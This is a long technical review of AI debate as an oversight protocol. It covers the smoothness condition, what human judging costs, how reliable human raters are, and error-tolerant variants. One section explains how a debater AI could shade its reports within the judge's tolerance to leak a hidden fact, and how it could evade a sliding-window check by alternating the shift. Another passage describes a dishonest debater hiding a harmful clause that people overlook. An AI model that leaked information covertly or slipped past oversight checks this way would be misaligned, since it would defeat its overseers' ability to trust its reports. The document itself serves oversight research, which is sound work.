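The formal version also replaces the two debaters' numbers with a random draw built into the protocol, so the computer hasn't checked the part where separate copies keep the draw fair. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description that accompanies the code, the proof covers correctness, measures time only by the number of questions to the oracle, and leaves out memory use. The formal theorem is slightly stronger than the paper's because it requires the condition on K only for the input under debate, not for all inputs. Some constants differ, and according to the paper, readers who are unsure should trust the formal ones.

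The formal statement gives 3/5 for both completeness and soundness. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked whether these were marks out of five, and Irving replied that they are probabilities of success and only need to exceed 1/2. A soundness of 3/5 here means that a false claim loses at least 60% of the time. The paper gives the same bound as 2/5, the maximum probability that a false claim wins.

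Including the whole history in every question makes each one unique, but K then has to cover shifts that depend on the history, and more procedures count as sensitive. For the M with a million pairs, K rises from about 16 to nearly 800. The number of human answers the judge needs grows with the square of K, so it rises more than two-thousandfold.

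## What the smoothness condition requires and what it costs

The judge's workload in the stochastic protocol depends on K, the sensitivity of M to small changes in human opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say the most interesting case is when K stays constant as M gets longer, but many natural computations don't meet this condition.

### The definition

Let p(z) be the probability that humans answer yes to question z, and let P(x) be the probability that M then outputs yes on input x. Replace the humans with any other oracle, and call the new probabilities p′(z) and P′(x). M is K-Lipschitz if, for every such replacement and every input x,

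|P(x) − P′(x)| < K · max |p(z) − p′(z)|

where the maximum runs over all questions z.

Some condition like this is necessary because small shifts add up, as in the earlier example of an M that outputs yes if any of 1,000 answers is yes. In general, shifts of about 1/T in every answer can greatly change the output probability, however long M is.

K never has to be larger than T. We can show this by running M once with each oracle and using the same random number to generate both answers to a question. If the two answer probabilities differ by at most δ, the two answers differ with probability at most δ. Over T steps, the runs diverge with probability at most Tδ, and if they never diverge, their outputs agree.

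But if K = T, the judge needs on the order of T² human answers, while a full run of M needs at most T. The judge saves work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T.

K also depends on the raters. The same majority vote can have a small K when people agree and a large K when they are split. This makes K hard to bound in practice, because the designer must choose the judge's tolerance before the debate, and so needs an upper bound on K for opinions nobody has collected yet.

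### K for a checklist and for a majority vote

For simple rules, K is easy to work out by counting pivotal answers. An answer is pivotal if reversing it alone would reverse M's output. Suppose M asks T questions, each answer is independently yes with probability p, and an extra yes never turns the output from yes to no. Then the slope of M's probability of outputting yes, as p changes, equals the expected number of pivotal answers. This is the Margulis–Russo formula, which *The pivotal set of a Boolean function* (Cerf, 2024) derives from first principles. K is at least the slope at the raters' actual p and at most the largest slope at any p.

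When every answer on a checklist is almost certainly yes, every answer is pivotal, because a single no would make the whole checklist come out no. K is therefore about T. This result does not require perfect agreement. A checklist's slope is always at least T times its chance of coming out yes, so K is at least 2T/3 for any checklist whose correct answer is yes under the 2/3 rule.

In a majority vote with evenly split raters, an answer is pivotal only if all the others are exactly tied. The probability of such a tie is about √(2/(πT)), so the expected number of pivotal answers is about √(2T/π), which is 8 for 100 questions and 80 for 10,000. According to the lecture notes *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012), no other rule of this kind has a steeper slope at an even split. For majority vote, K² is about 0.64T, so the judge's work grows in proportion to T, as the work of a full run does.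 An exactly even split leaves M without a correct answer, but the judge's work still grows in proportion to T when the raters lean just enough for M to output yes two thirds of the time, because the slope is then 91% as steep.

For any fixed p, the slope of such a rule is at most a constant times √T (an exercise in *Lectures on noise sensitivity and percolation*, 2011). The slope can reach the order of T only if p changes with T, as it does for checklists, because longer checklists need answers closer to certainty to pass.

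A majority vote becomes much smoother when the raters lean clearly one way. Suppose each answer is yes with probability p = 1/2 + γ. If p shifts by γ or more, the output probability changes by at most 1, and so by at most 1/γ times the shift. A smaller shift keeps p above 1/2, where the slope falls as p rises. The average slope over that shift is therefore no greater than the average between 1/2 and 1/2 + γ, which is at most 1/(2γ). So K is at most 1/γ, whatever T is. If 60% of raters say yes, K is at most 10, and if 75% do, it is at most 4.

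M could get K down to 1 by picking one of its T questions at random and outputting the answer. Its output probability is then the average of the answer probabilities, so it can't change by more than the largest change among them.

### Asking each question many times

Chen and colleagues suggest using redundancy to make computations tolerate wrong answers, either by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. A short calculation, not a published theorem, shows how much repetition changes K.

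Suppose each of a checklist's T questions has a margin of at least γ, meaning that at least a 1/2 + γ share of raters give the same answer. M samples r independent answers to each question and takes the majority. By a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average of independent answers is likely to be from its expected value, the majority answer to a given question differs from the one most raters would give with probability at most e^(−2rγ²).

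If all the answer probabilities shift by less than γ/2, every question keeps a margin of at least γ/2, so each majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−rγ²/2). With r = 4 ln T/γ², the chance that any of the T majorities is wrong is at most 1/T. If the shift is γ/2 or more, the output probability can change by at most 1, which is at most 2/γ times the shift. K is therefore at most 2/γ, which doesn't depend on the length of the checklist.

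The definition also requires very small shifts to have proportionally small effects. In a repeated checklist, an answer can be pivotal only if the other answers to the same question are tied. For γ = 0.1 and at least 100 questions, the expected number of pivotal answers is below 2/γ, as required.

Suppose a checklist has 1,000 sound steps and three quarters of raters accept each one. M would almost never output yes with one answer per step, but it almost always does with about 440 answers per step, in which case K is at most 8. For any 1,000-step checklist on which M outputs yes with only one answer per step, K is at least 667.

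*Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) studies algorithms that read n bits by asking questions whose answers flip independently with a fixed probability. Asking each question on the order of log n times is always enough. For some rules, such as whether the number of yes answers is odd, no algorithm can do substantially better. A checklist needs fewer repetitions, because the algorithm can decide as it goes which questions to repeat instead of repeating them all equally often. If a quarter of the answers flip and the algorithm may be wrong 1% of the time, the paper's formula gives about 8.4 answers per question for a checklist, without any allowance for a debater's misreports.

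Repeating a question doesn't help if raters split evenly on it. The majority of r answers is still yes half of the time, and the slope of that probability with respect to each rater's chance of saying yes rises from 1 to about √(2r/π), so repetition makes the result more sensitive to small changes in that chance. One such question in an otherwise perfect checklist leaves M with no correct answer, and two make the correct answer no. Repetition can help when there is a slight majority, but it takes many answers. With 51% agreement and 1,000 questions, the formula for r gives about 276,000 per question. The designer also has to know the margin, or at least a lower bound on it, in advance.

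### The price in human answers

In slides on their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list the expense of human judgment as a challenge for debate theory and call for tight bounds on the precise number of questions put to humans. The protocol's constants require 192m² ln 100 questions each time B stops a debate. For K = 1, this is 19.9 million, which was rounded to 20 million earlier, and the number grows in proportion to K².

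These constants are not optimized. The judge's poll must be within 1/(8m) of the true share with probability 98%. The proof uses a version of the Chernoff bound in which a poll of N answers is off by s or more with probability at most 2e^(−s²N/3). Hoeffding's inequality gives 2e^(−2s²N) for the same event, so a sixth as many answers are enough, or about 3.3 million for K = 1. A better statistical analysis can't reduce the number much further. For an evenly split question, a direct calculation with the normal distribution still gives 1.9 million.

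The table applies both counts to computations with 10,000 questions. A full run of any of them takes at most 10,000 human answers.

| Computation with 10,000 questions | K | Answers for the judge, paper's constants | Answers for the judge, Hoeffding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checklist, nearly certain answers | 10,000 | 2,000 trillion | 330 trillion |
| Majority, raters evenly split | 80 | 127 billion | 21 billion |
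| Majority, 60% agree | 10 | 2 billion | 330 million |
| Majority, 75% agree | 4 | 318 million | 53 million |
| One question picked at random | 1 | 19.9 million | 3.3 million |

In every row, running M directly takes far fewer human answers than debate. It is also more reliable, because a full run gives the correct answer more than two thirds of the time, while the theorem guarantees only that the honest debater wins 60% of the time. Even for K = 1, debate saves human answers only if M has more than 3.3 million questions. A majority vote with a clear margin doesn't need debate. If 60% of raters favor the same answer, about 200 answers to randomly chosen questions give the right result 98% of the time.

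Debate is more useful when one bad step among thousands can decide the outcome, since a random sample would probably miss that step. The repeated checklist is such a case, but setting m = 150K there requires far more answers than necessary. The proof uses K only to show that shifts smaller than 1/m change M's output probability by at most 1/150. In the checklist with 1,000 steps and 75% agreement, K is at most 8, and the formula leads to 1.3 billion answers. But shifts of up to 1/8 change the output probability by no more than 1/1,000, so m = 8 is enough. The judge's tolerance then widens to about three percentage points, and by Hoeffding's inequality the judge needs only about 9,400 answers.

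By this calculation, the honest side wins more than 90% of the time. A can also know the raters less precisely, with errors of up to 1.6 percentage points instead of less than a tenth of a point. Repeated questions cause no trouble here, for the same reason as in a majority vote.

A full run of the repeated checklist takes about 440,000 human answers, nearly 50 times as many as debate. The most efficient direct method takes 8.4 answers per question, or about 8,400 for 1,000 steps, which is slightly fewer than the debate judge needs. But that total grows with the number of steps, while the judge's stays the same, so debate needs fewer answers at 10,000 steps and far fewer at a million.

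A proof in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) also shows that a true claim is safe without any limit on K. An honest A reports the average of a set of simulated answers. This average can be too high or too low, but it is right in expectation, so the steps come out yes exactly as often as they would in a real run of M, and A's small errors don't add up. The limit is needed only against a dishonest A, whose errors can all point the same way.

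This matters for checklists, such as a claim by A that every clause of a contract is right. Suppose the claim is false because of one clause that only 10% of raters would accept. Small lies about that clause raise its chance of passing by less than 1/m, and lies about the other clauses don't help. With m = 150, the guarantee therefore holds for a contract of any length, even though K is about T by the definition.

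The smoothness condition fails if the checklist counts as false only because many small doubts add up. If a checklist has 110 steps and 99% of raters accept each one, the chance of a yes is 33%. A can raise that to 44% by overstating each probability by a quarter of a percentage point, which an honest B usually lets pass. The condition also fails if A defends the opposite kind of claim, that at least one clause is wrong, because a small lie at every step then adds up to a large chance of a false alarm.

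### Shading reports within the tolerance

The judge needs a tolerance because polls of people are noisy, and the tolerance leaves A some freedom in what to report. Holland and colleagues study how A could use this freedom for purposes other than winning.

In the model, a debater has a task objective, which is to win, and a latent objective, which can be any other effect of its messages. It looks for the strategy that serves both best while keeping its chance of winning above a set level. In the main example, debater A knows a hidden fact Q, which is not part of the question and is either +1 or −1. A wants the record of the debate to carry information about Q. For instance, the debate might be about whether a bridge is unsafe, and Q might be whether neglected maintenance caused the damage.

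A first estimates each probability honestly, then adds a small amount Δ to its report if Q is +1 and subtracts Δ if Q is −1. The protocol draws each step's result with the probability A reported, so the record will contain slightly more yes results when Q is +1.

If Δ is below 1/(16m), A's chance of winning against an honest B stays within about 1.3 percentage points of the probability that M outputs yes. When M repeats a question, the proof has the same gap as the original proof, but A can't exploit it by shading every report by the same amount.

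Holland and colleagues measure the leak as the reduction, in bits, in a reader's uncertainty about Q after seeing the record. They prove that this leak grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, up to a ceiling set by the reader's initial uncertainty. (Their discussion has ΔT in one place, but the theorem and its proof have Δ²T.) For a fixed Δ, the leak can therefore grow linearly with the number of rounds. The theorem assumes that every answer probability lies between 1% and 99%, because nearly certain answers can be shaded only slightly.

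For K = 1, the largest Δ in this safe range is 1/2400, or 0.04 percentage points. Suppose the raters are evenly split on every question, Q is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a reader knows the true answer probabilities. After 100 rounds, the reader can guess Q correctly 50.3% of the time, so the leak is negligible. This rises to 80% after a million rounds and above 99% after ten million.

Debates this long are also the ones in which the protocol saves human work, because the leak and the comparison between a full run of M and the judge's poll both depend on T/m². On evenly split questions, the reader's guess is already right about 94% of the time at the length where, by the Hoeffding count, a debate starts to need fewer human answers than a full run. A coarser tolerance reduces the number of human answers the poll needs but gives A more room for shading, so the percentage stays the same.

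Holland and colleagues assume that the verifier sees the result of every step. In the original protocol, the judge reads only the last result if nobody stops the debate, so the leak would mainly reach auditors, or other AI systems that use the record later. They mention restricting access to the record as one remedy. If B stops the debate, the judge sees A's exact report, which can reveal Q. An honest average of R simulated answers is a multiple of 1/R, but a report that A has shifted usually isn't, so a reader who knows R and Δ can tell which way A shifted it.

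The proposed countermeasure is a sliding-window check, in which B may challenge the last W reports together. The judge then polls people about each one and adds up the differences between the polls and the reports. Honest errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of W, while a constant shift of Δ adds up to WΔ. The judge rules against A if the sum reaches √W/(4m). With this check, an honest A who defends a correct yes still wins at least 60% of the time, and an A who applies a constant shift of 1/(m√W) or more wins at most one debate in 150.

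The check requires many human answers. To detect a Δ of 1/(16m), the upper end of the safe range, the window must cover 256 rounds. For K = 1, the paper's sample sizes then add up to about 11 billion human answers, more than 500 times as many as for a single disputed report. The check still misses a smaller Δ, which leaks just as much in a long enough debate. Keeping Δ²T below 1 requires a window of at least T/m² rounds. Even with the smaller Hoeffding samples, the judge would then need about 147 human answers for every round of the debate, far more than a full run of M would need.

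A could also evade the check by changing the direction of its shading in a fixed pattern. For example, when Q is +1, A could add Δ in odd rounds and subtract it in even rounds, and when Q is −1, it could do the reverse. The differences would cancel within the window, but a reader who knew the pattern could still recover Q. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee limits only the disclosure strategy they studied and doesn't make the record confidential.

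Some leaks involve no misreporting. In another of their examples, M searches a list for a marked entry, and any marked entry is a correct answer. If the search slightly favors one half of the list when Q is +1 and the other half when Q is −1, the entry it finds is evidence about Q. A poll about whether that entry is marked would not detect the leak.

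## Whether human raters behave as the model assumes

The guarantees for the stochastic protocol apply to people only if their answers behave like the oracle's. This requires four things:

1. Each answer is an independent draw.
2. The probability of a yes to a given question stays fixed.
3. That probability doesn't depend on how the debaters present the question.
4. The debaters can estimate it closely.

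The stochastic oracle is meant to represent disagreement between raters, so disagreement alone is not an objection to the model. How much people disagree varies with the kind of question. In *ragR* (2026), two annotators agreed on at least 95% of narrow checks, such as whether a text supports a statement. In *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), three raters graded the relevance of engineering documents on a three-level scale and all gave the same grade to 63.8% of 290 items. The quality of legal work is even harder to agree on. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators compared pieces of legal work, and each annotator's preference matched the majority of the others 66.2% of the time.

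### Independence

If raters' answers are correlated, a large panel carries less information than its size suggests. Suppose that n raters answer and that any two answers have correlation c. The variance of the average is then 1 + (n−1)c times as large as it would be for n independent raters. The panel is therefore worth only

n / (1 + (n−1)c)

independent raters. At c = 0.1, ten raters are worth 5.3 independent ones, a hundred are worth 9.2 and a thousand are worth 9.9. As *Odds Law* (2026) points out, the value never exceeds 1/c, which is ten people here. If this limit applied to the judge's poll in the 2023 protocol, 20 million answers would typically miss an evenly split share by about 16 percentage points, and the protocol would be useless.

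Whether the limit applies depends on what the oracle stands for. If the oracle's probability is the share of some population that would answer yes, and the judge picks people from that population at random, their answers are independent, however many prejudices they have in common. For example, if 70% of people think Reno is east of Los Angeles, the next respondent has a 70% chance of making that mistake, whatever the previous one answered. The common mistake is already included in the oracle's probability, which the poll measures accurately.

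The correlation appears when one compares answers with the truth across many questions. Suppose one question in ten is like the Reno question, with 70% of people wrong, and 10% of people are wrong on each of the others. A random person is then wrong 16% of the time. The correlation between two people's errors is about 0.24, so by the formula no panel is equivalent to more than about four independent people. A very large panel is wrong on the Reno-like questions and right on the rest, for an error rate of 10%. *Odds Law* proves in general that, for yes-or-no votes, a panel's error rate approaches the probability that a question is one most people get wrong as the panel grows. This remaining error is persistent error in the terms used for debate.

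*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that ten human labels per item are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. By the formula, this corresponds to correlations of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. In these datasets, 100 people labeled each item, for example by saying whether one sentence follows from another. But Kohli drew the ten labels independently from each item's overall distribution, so the correlation comes entirely from some items being harder than others, and it doesn't weaken a poll on a single item. Kohli also counted the majority answer of the 100 people as correct, so the data can't show how often the majority is wrong.

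Panels of AI judges did worse. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on the same datasets. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models were equivalent to 3.5 independent votes, and two judges that differed only in their random training seed still had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39. A developer who replaced the human poll with AI judges couldn't restore independence by sampling more of them, because copies of a few models are not a random sample of people.

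### Repeated answers and drifting standards

People often change their answers, as the handwriting examiners did. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between pairs of AI responses to their own questions and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. They did so in 74% of cases where they had first called one response much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

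Such changes fit the stochastic model well. Ignoring ties, the overall figure is what we would see if every person gave one answer with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2 in each comparison, since they would then repeat an answer with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The changes can also be small. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. When they rated the same pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the responses reversed, they gave exactly the same rating in 16 to 19 of 24 cases, depending on the aspect they were rating, and the average change was at most a third of a point.

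In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored how subjective some texts were and later scored them again. Surprisingly, their second scores correlated more strongly with each other (0.68) than with their own first scores (0.58 and 0.42). Independent noise in each round could explain this if the texts chosen for rescoring included many with large initial disagreements, since some of those disagreements would have come from chance errors that wouldn't repeat.

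A change in a rater's standards is more troublesome. *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) followed one annotator who rated images again after six months. Agreement between the two rounds was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The annotator had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented people, apparently through practice, and most of the images rated inconsistently were not ambiguous. This is only one person, but a whole profession can change its standards too. Debaters learn about human judgment from past answers, while the judge polls people today. If the share of yes answers has moved by one percentage point in the meantime, an honest A who reports the old figure will almost certainly fail the judge's poll for K = 1.

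Some answers may express no opinion at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave nearly random answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a rater who picks one response in 75% of contexts can have a real but weak preference, and the stochastic oracle would also treat the rater's choices this way. They object to applying the same treatment to answers that have no underlying preference or that follow the surface wording.

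Their reanalysis of ratings of harmful content suggests that the difference matters. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent annotators had only added noise around the same opinions, removing them should have had little effect on the average. In debate theory, the correct answer depends on the oracle's probabilities, so choosing which raters to count can change which answer is correct in the model.

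Inconsistency also matters for specialized questions, where the judge may have access to only 1,000 qualified people. If each person always answered a question the same way, the judge could ask everyone once and know the group's share of yes answers exactly, without needing millions of answers. If each person instead gives their usual answer only 80% of the time, asking everyone once still misses the group's long-run share by about 1.3 percentage points, several times the tolerance for K = 1.

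### What the debaters put in front of the rater

Framing effects are easy to handle in the formal model, because M writes the question and a different wording counts as a different question with its own probability. In the caffeine example, however, A collects the passages a rater needs to judge a study, so A partly decides what the rater reads. The researcher could give raters a neutral question without A's passages, but then the raters would have to find the relevant passages themselves.

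Wording can change people's choices even when the information is the same. Ghafouri and colleagues' review gives the well-known example that people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of a 10% mortality rate. For K = 1, framing would exceed the judge's tolerance if it shifted the share of yes answers by only a fifth of a percentage point.

Seeing an AI's conclusion can also change raters' opinions. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers long answers by an older AI model, GPT-4, to questions about law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. After checking the claims online, the participants were more confident in the AI's answers, even when those answers were wrong. If every rater in a poll sees the same AI answer, random sampling still makes their responses independent, but the poll measures the opinion of people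 who have seen that answer. Debaters could use this effect to change the oracle's probability, which the theorem assumes they can't.

### Human judges in an AI debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report a larger experiment that measured how much debaters can change people's judgments. They analyzed answers from 507 people in five conditions to questions about ten scientific and technological subjects, such as supersonic aircraft and nuclear fusion. Participants first said which of two general statements about a subject they believed. They then chose between two specific claims, one true and one false, and gave their confidence. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each, and answered again. In a comparison condition called consultancy, a single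 AI argued for one assigned claim and the participant could ask it questions.

Among the 92 people who read a debate about the same claims and answered alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. About 21% switched from the false claim to the true one and 4% switched the other way. Consultancy changed more answers but did not improve accuracy overall. Of its 80 participants, 20% switched to the true claim and 22.5% switched to the false one. Participants' average confidence still rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

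This is encouraging for the original idea of debate, in which a judge is supposed to learn from reading the arguments, but less so for the oracle model. A quarter of the people who read a debate changed their answers, and more than two fifths did so after talking to a single AI. The share of people who endorse a claim therefore depends heavily on who has been arguing with them. For the model to apply, M has to specify what the raters read before they answer.

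Reading the debates had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges that were given no instructions about what to believe. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not statistically significant), and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The contrast in the paper's title is about improvement, not final accuracy. The stronger models ended well above the human judges, but they probably knew many of the answers already, while the humans had more to learn.

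Signal detection theory, a standard model in psychology, helps to describe what changed in the human judges. In this model, a person perceives some noisy amount of evidence for a claim and accepts the claim if the amount exceeds a threshold. The ability to tell true claims from false ones is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where the hit rate is the share of true claims the person accepts, the false alarm rate is the share of false claims the person accepts, and z converts a probability into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of 0 means that the person can't tell them apart. The threshold is a separate quantity, so a person can be good at telling claims apart and still accept too many of them.

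One can apply this analysis to Carro and colleagues' data by measuring how often people accepted the claim that fitted their general belief. Before the debate, they accepted it 62% of the time when it was true and 80% of the time when it was false, for a d′ of −0.54. After the debate, they accepted it 70% and 56% of the time, for a d′ of 0.39. The threshold also moved closer to neutral, although people still favored claims that fitted their beliefs. The changes within the two belief groups are not statistically significant on their own, so these results describe only the sample. If the whole population shares such a bias, asking more people averages out the noise in what each person perceives but does not move the threshold.

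### Voting by groups of judges

Carro and colleagues also combined the answers of people who had read the same debate into 72 artificial groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Part of this gain comes from voting itself, because a majority vote exaggerates whichever answer the members lean toward. The members' individual accuracy rose by only 13 points, but judges in the study went from slightly below 50% on average to above it. Weighting the votes by confidence raised the final figure to 65.3%, a gain of only two groups.

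The groups' starting beliefs mattered more. After the debate, the vote was right 83% of the time in groups where most members began with the true general belief, and 42% of the time, up from 19%, in groups where most began with the false one. Larger groups that mostly began with the false belief might do worse. In the main debate condition, people who started with that belief were right 44% of the time afterward. If eleven independent judges each have a 44% chance of being right on a question, their majority is right only about 35% of the time.

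Discussion among the judges didn't improve accuracy either. In live chat rooms of two to four people, accuracy was 63.0% before discussion and 62.2% after, while average confidence rose by about five points. A poll requires separate answers anyway, because judges who talk to each other are no longer independent draws.

All the groups of seven in the study consisted of AI models rather than people, and enlarging a panel from three to seven did not significantly change accuracy. The judges in the voting panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and in half of these panels most copies had instructions to hold the false belief. When panels of seven discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in those with several different models and personas, and fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in those with identical models. Carro and colleagues varied models and personas together, so they can't tell which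 helped.

### Predicting the raters

For K = 1, an honest A has to predict the share of yes answers to within a twelfth of a percentage point, so a good guess at the majority answer is not enough. Kohli's nine models, released in 2024 and 2025, missed the majority answer of 100 people on 28% to 36% of the items in the main dataset. Two thirds of these items came from the middle and upper ranges of human disagreement, and on a closely divided item, a small error in the estimated share can lead a model to pick the wrong majority. Even so, the models fell far short of the accuracy that the protocol requires.

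Individual choices are also hard to predict. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a general AI judge predicted which response people would strongly prefer with 59.6% accuracy, and a model trained on such choices reached 72.8%. Perfect accuracy isn't possible, because people don't always repeat their own choices. If they repeat a strong preference 74% of the time, even a perfect model of each person's tendencies would be right at most about 85% of the time, again ignoring ties.

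Today's datasets can't show whether stronger models meet the protocol's requirement. With 100 answers per item, the measured share for an evenly split question has a standard error of five percentage points, 60 times the error an honest A is allowed to make. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also note that developers commonly train a reward model on a limited number of human judgments and use it in place of people during training. The judge would then be polling an imperfect copy of the raters, and repeating the poll can't correct the copy's mistakes.

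## Judges who are always wrong on some questions

In the stochastic model, the oracle can be unpredictable but never mistaken, because its answer probabilities define the correct answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues end their 2023 paper by asking what happens if the oracle answers incorrectly on some subset of questions. They suggest two versions of the problem. In one, the subset can be any set of limited size, so a proof has to cover the worst set an adversary could pick. In the other, the subset is random, and the answers inside it can be wrong in any way.

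### One misjudged question is enough

Suppose people always misjudge 1% of sound contract clauses. A contract with 100 sound clauses then has a 63% chance of containing at least one that people misjudge, as with the 100-step checklist described earlier. If it does, B can find that clause and dispute it, because debaters can predict human answers, and the judge will reject a sound contract.

The table shows the chance that a sound contract loses when B picks the clause. In the last column, the judge asks three different questions about the disputed clause and takes the majority answer.

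| Clauses | Fresh noise, 1% of answers | Persistent error, 1% of questions | Persistent error, three different questions per clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 63.4% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99.996% | 25.8% |

Length matters only for persistent error, because only then is one clause a better target for B than another.

The last column assumes that errors are random and independent, so a person who misjudges one question about a clause is no more likely to misjudge the other two. Asking different questions then helps as much as repeating a question does when the noise is fresh each time. An adversary would put all three questions about one clause into the subset that the judge always gets wrong, and the chance of a wrong verdict would be the same as with a single question. Real misconceptions are often closer to this case. Someone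 who misunderstands a legal term will probably misjudge every question that depends on it. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes human biases as highly correlated across time and judges.

Persistent error also helps a dishonest A. If A drafts the contract and wants to include a harmful clause, it can search for one whose harm people overlook. If people overlook 1% of harmful clauses, A has a 63% chance of finding such a clause among 100 candidates and is almost certain to find one among 1,000.

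The smoothness condition from 2023 doesn't protect against this, because it measures the difference between two oracles by their largest difference on any single question. Suppose 98% of raters should accept a clause but only 2% do. The largest difference is then at least 0.96, even if people judge every other question perfectly. For K = 1, the condition lets M's output probability move by almost 0.96. The average difference over 10,000 questions would be less than one hundredth of a percentage point, but the theorem can't use an average. An honest A in the 2023 protocol would also have to report 2% for this clause, since its task is to predict the raters.

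### Letting B overwrite some answers

In a May 2025 post, Irving looks for a debate protocol that tolerates such errors. He starts from a computation N that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which questions these are. Developers would have to handle known errors in other ways. Irving wants an assumption about people that is plausible in advance, testable by experiment, and usable in a proof.

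Debater A tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and B tries to refute it. B also chooses a classifier R, which marks each possible question with a 1 or a 0. If the debate puts a question marked 1 to a human, B may replace the human's answer with any other. R has to be selective:

Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε, for x drawn from μ.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, A can win if and only if it has an argument that survives errors in any ε-fraction of the answers. If A has such an argument, no permitted R helps B. Otherwise, each argument A could make depends on some set of answers with total weight at most ε, and B can win by marking that set and rewriting the answers in it.

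This rule protects the judge from false claims. Suppose a claim is false, but human errors would lead N to accept it. By assumption, these errors have a total weight of at most ε, so B can mark them and restore the correct answers, and N then rejects the claim. B doesn't need to know which answers are wrong, because it can mark any set within its allowance that reverses the result, and the real errors form at least one such set.

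A dishonest B can defeat a true claim by replacing correct answers with wrong ones. In the earlier example of a majority vote, 66 of 99 papers support a claim, so B has to flip 17 to change the result. If μ gives all 99 questions equal weight and ε is 10%, B can flip only nine, and A wins. If only 50 papers support the claim, B can win by flipping one. So if A loses, its argument was too fragile, but the claim may still be true.

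Human errors can also add to B's changes. If people wrongly reject 10 of the 66 supporting papers, B needs to flip only seven more. To be sure of winning, A needs an argument that would survive errors in up to twice the fraction ε.

Checklists do worse under this rule. B has to defeat only one clause, and repeating a question doesn't help because R marks every copy of it. If M asks several different questions about each clause and takes the majority answer, B has to rewrite just over half of the questions about one clause, which is never more than 1% of all the questions about a 100-clause contract. If μ weights these questions equally, an ε of 1% is enough for B to defeat the checklist on every such contract, however many questions M asks about each clause. For a checklist with T clauses, an ε of 1/T is enough, so longer checklists need more accurate people.

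### A frozen copy of B

B can't write R down, because R has to cover every possible question. For questions 100 bits long, a complete table would have about 10³⁰ entries. Irving's solution is to let a frozen copy of B, called Cliff, act as the classifier:

1. The debate starts with a question.
2. The protocol saves a snapshot of B's current state. This is Cliff.
3. The protocol draws sample questions from μ and asks Cliff about each one, to check that Cliff doesn't reject more than the permitted fraction.
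4. A and B debate. If a question for the human comes up and Cliff rejects it, B may set the answer.

Cliff returns to the saved state before every query, so it can't adjust its answers based on earlier ones, and it treats the same question the same way throughout the debate. The check in step 3 requires no human answers. With 10,000 sampled questions and a cutoff of 150 rejections, the protocol would pass a 2% rejection rate, or fail a permitted 1% rate, less than once in a thousand tries.

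The set R of questions that Cliff rejects is fixed before the debate starts, so both debaters can know it. This can help an honest A. Suppose A has two separate arguments for a true claim, and each depends on a different question with weight ε. Cliff can reject only one of these questions, so A uses the argument that depends on the other. If B could choose R after A had committed to an argument, B would include the question that argument depends on.

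Irving points out that Cliff may have to think through a great deal in advance, which could be very hard. The protocol could instead build Cliff step by step as the debate moves down the tree of subclaims, but Irving doesn't know how to do this. This is difficult because different branches can lead to the same question. In the caffeine review, a doubt about how one trial assigned its participants could affect several subclaims, so B can't give each branch its own share of ε.

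The result assumes unlimited debaters, and it may also change for debaters with realistic limits. A debater restricted to small circuits, a standard model of limited computation, can consider only sets of questions that have an efficient description. If people's errors follow no pattern that B can describe, B may be unable to mark them. Irving suspects that something meaningful can still be proved for limited debaters, but isn't confident.

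### Errors on which questions?

Whether people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions depends on μ, the distribution of questions, and Irving calls the protocol misleading until someone specifies μ. A natural distribution might consist of the questions people normally receive. The induced distribution, which consists of the questions trained debaters put to the judge at the end of their debates, could be very different.

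Suppose that people are wrong on 1% of natural questions. Debaters could in principle steer every debate to one of those questions, and the judge would always be wrong even though people are right on 99% of natural questions. In the milder case of the 100-clause contract, people misjudge only 1% of clauses, but if B disputes a misjudged clause whenever one exists, 63% of debates over sound contracts end on a question that people get wrong.

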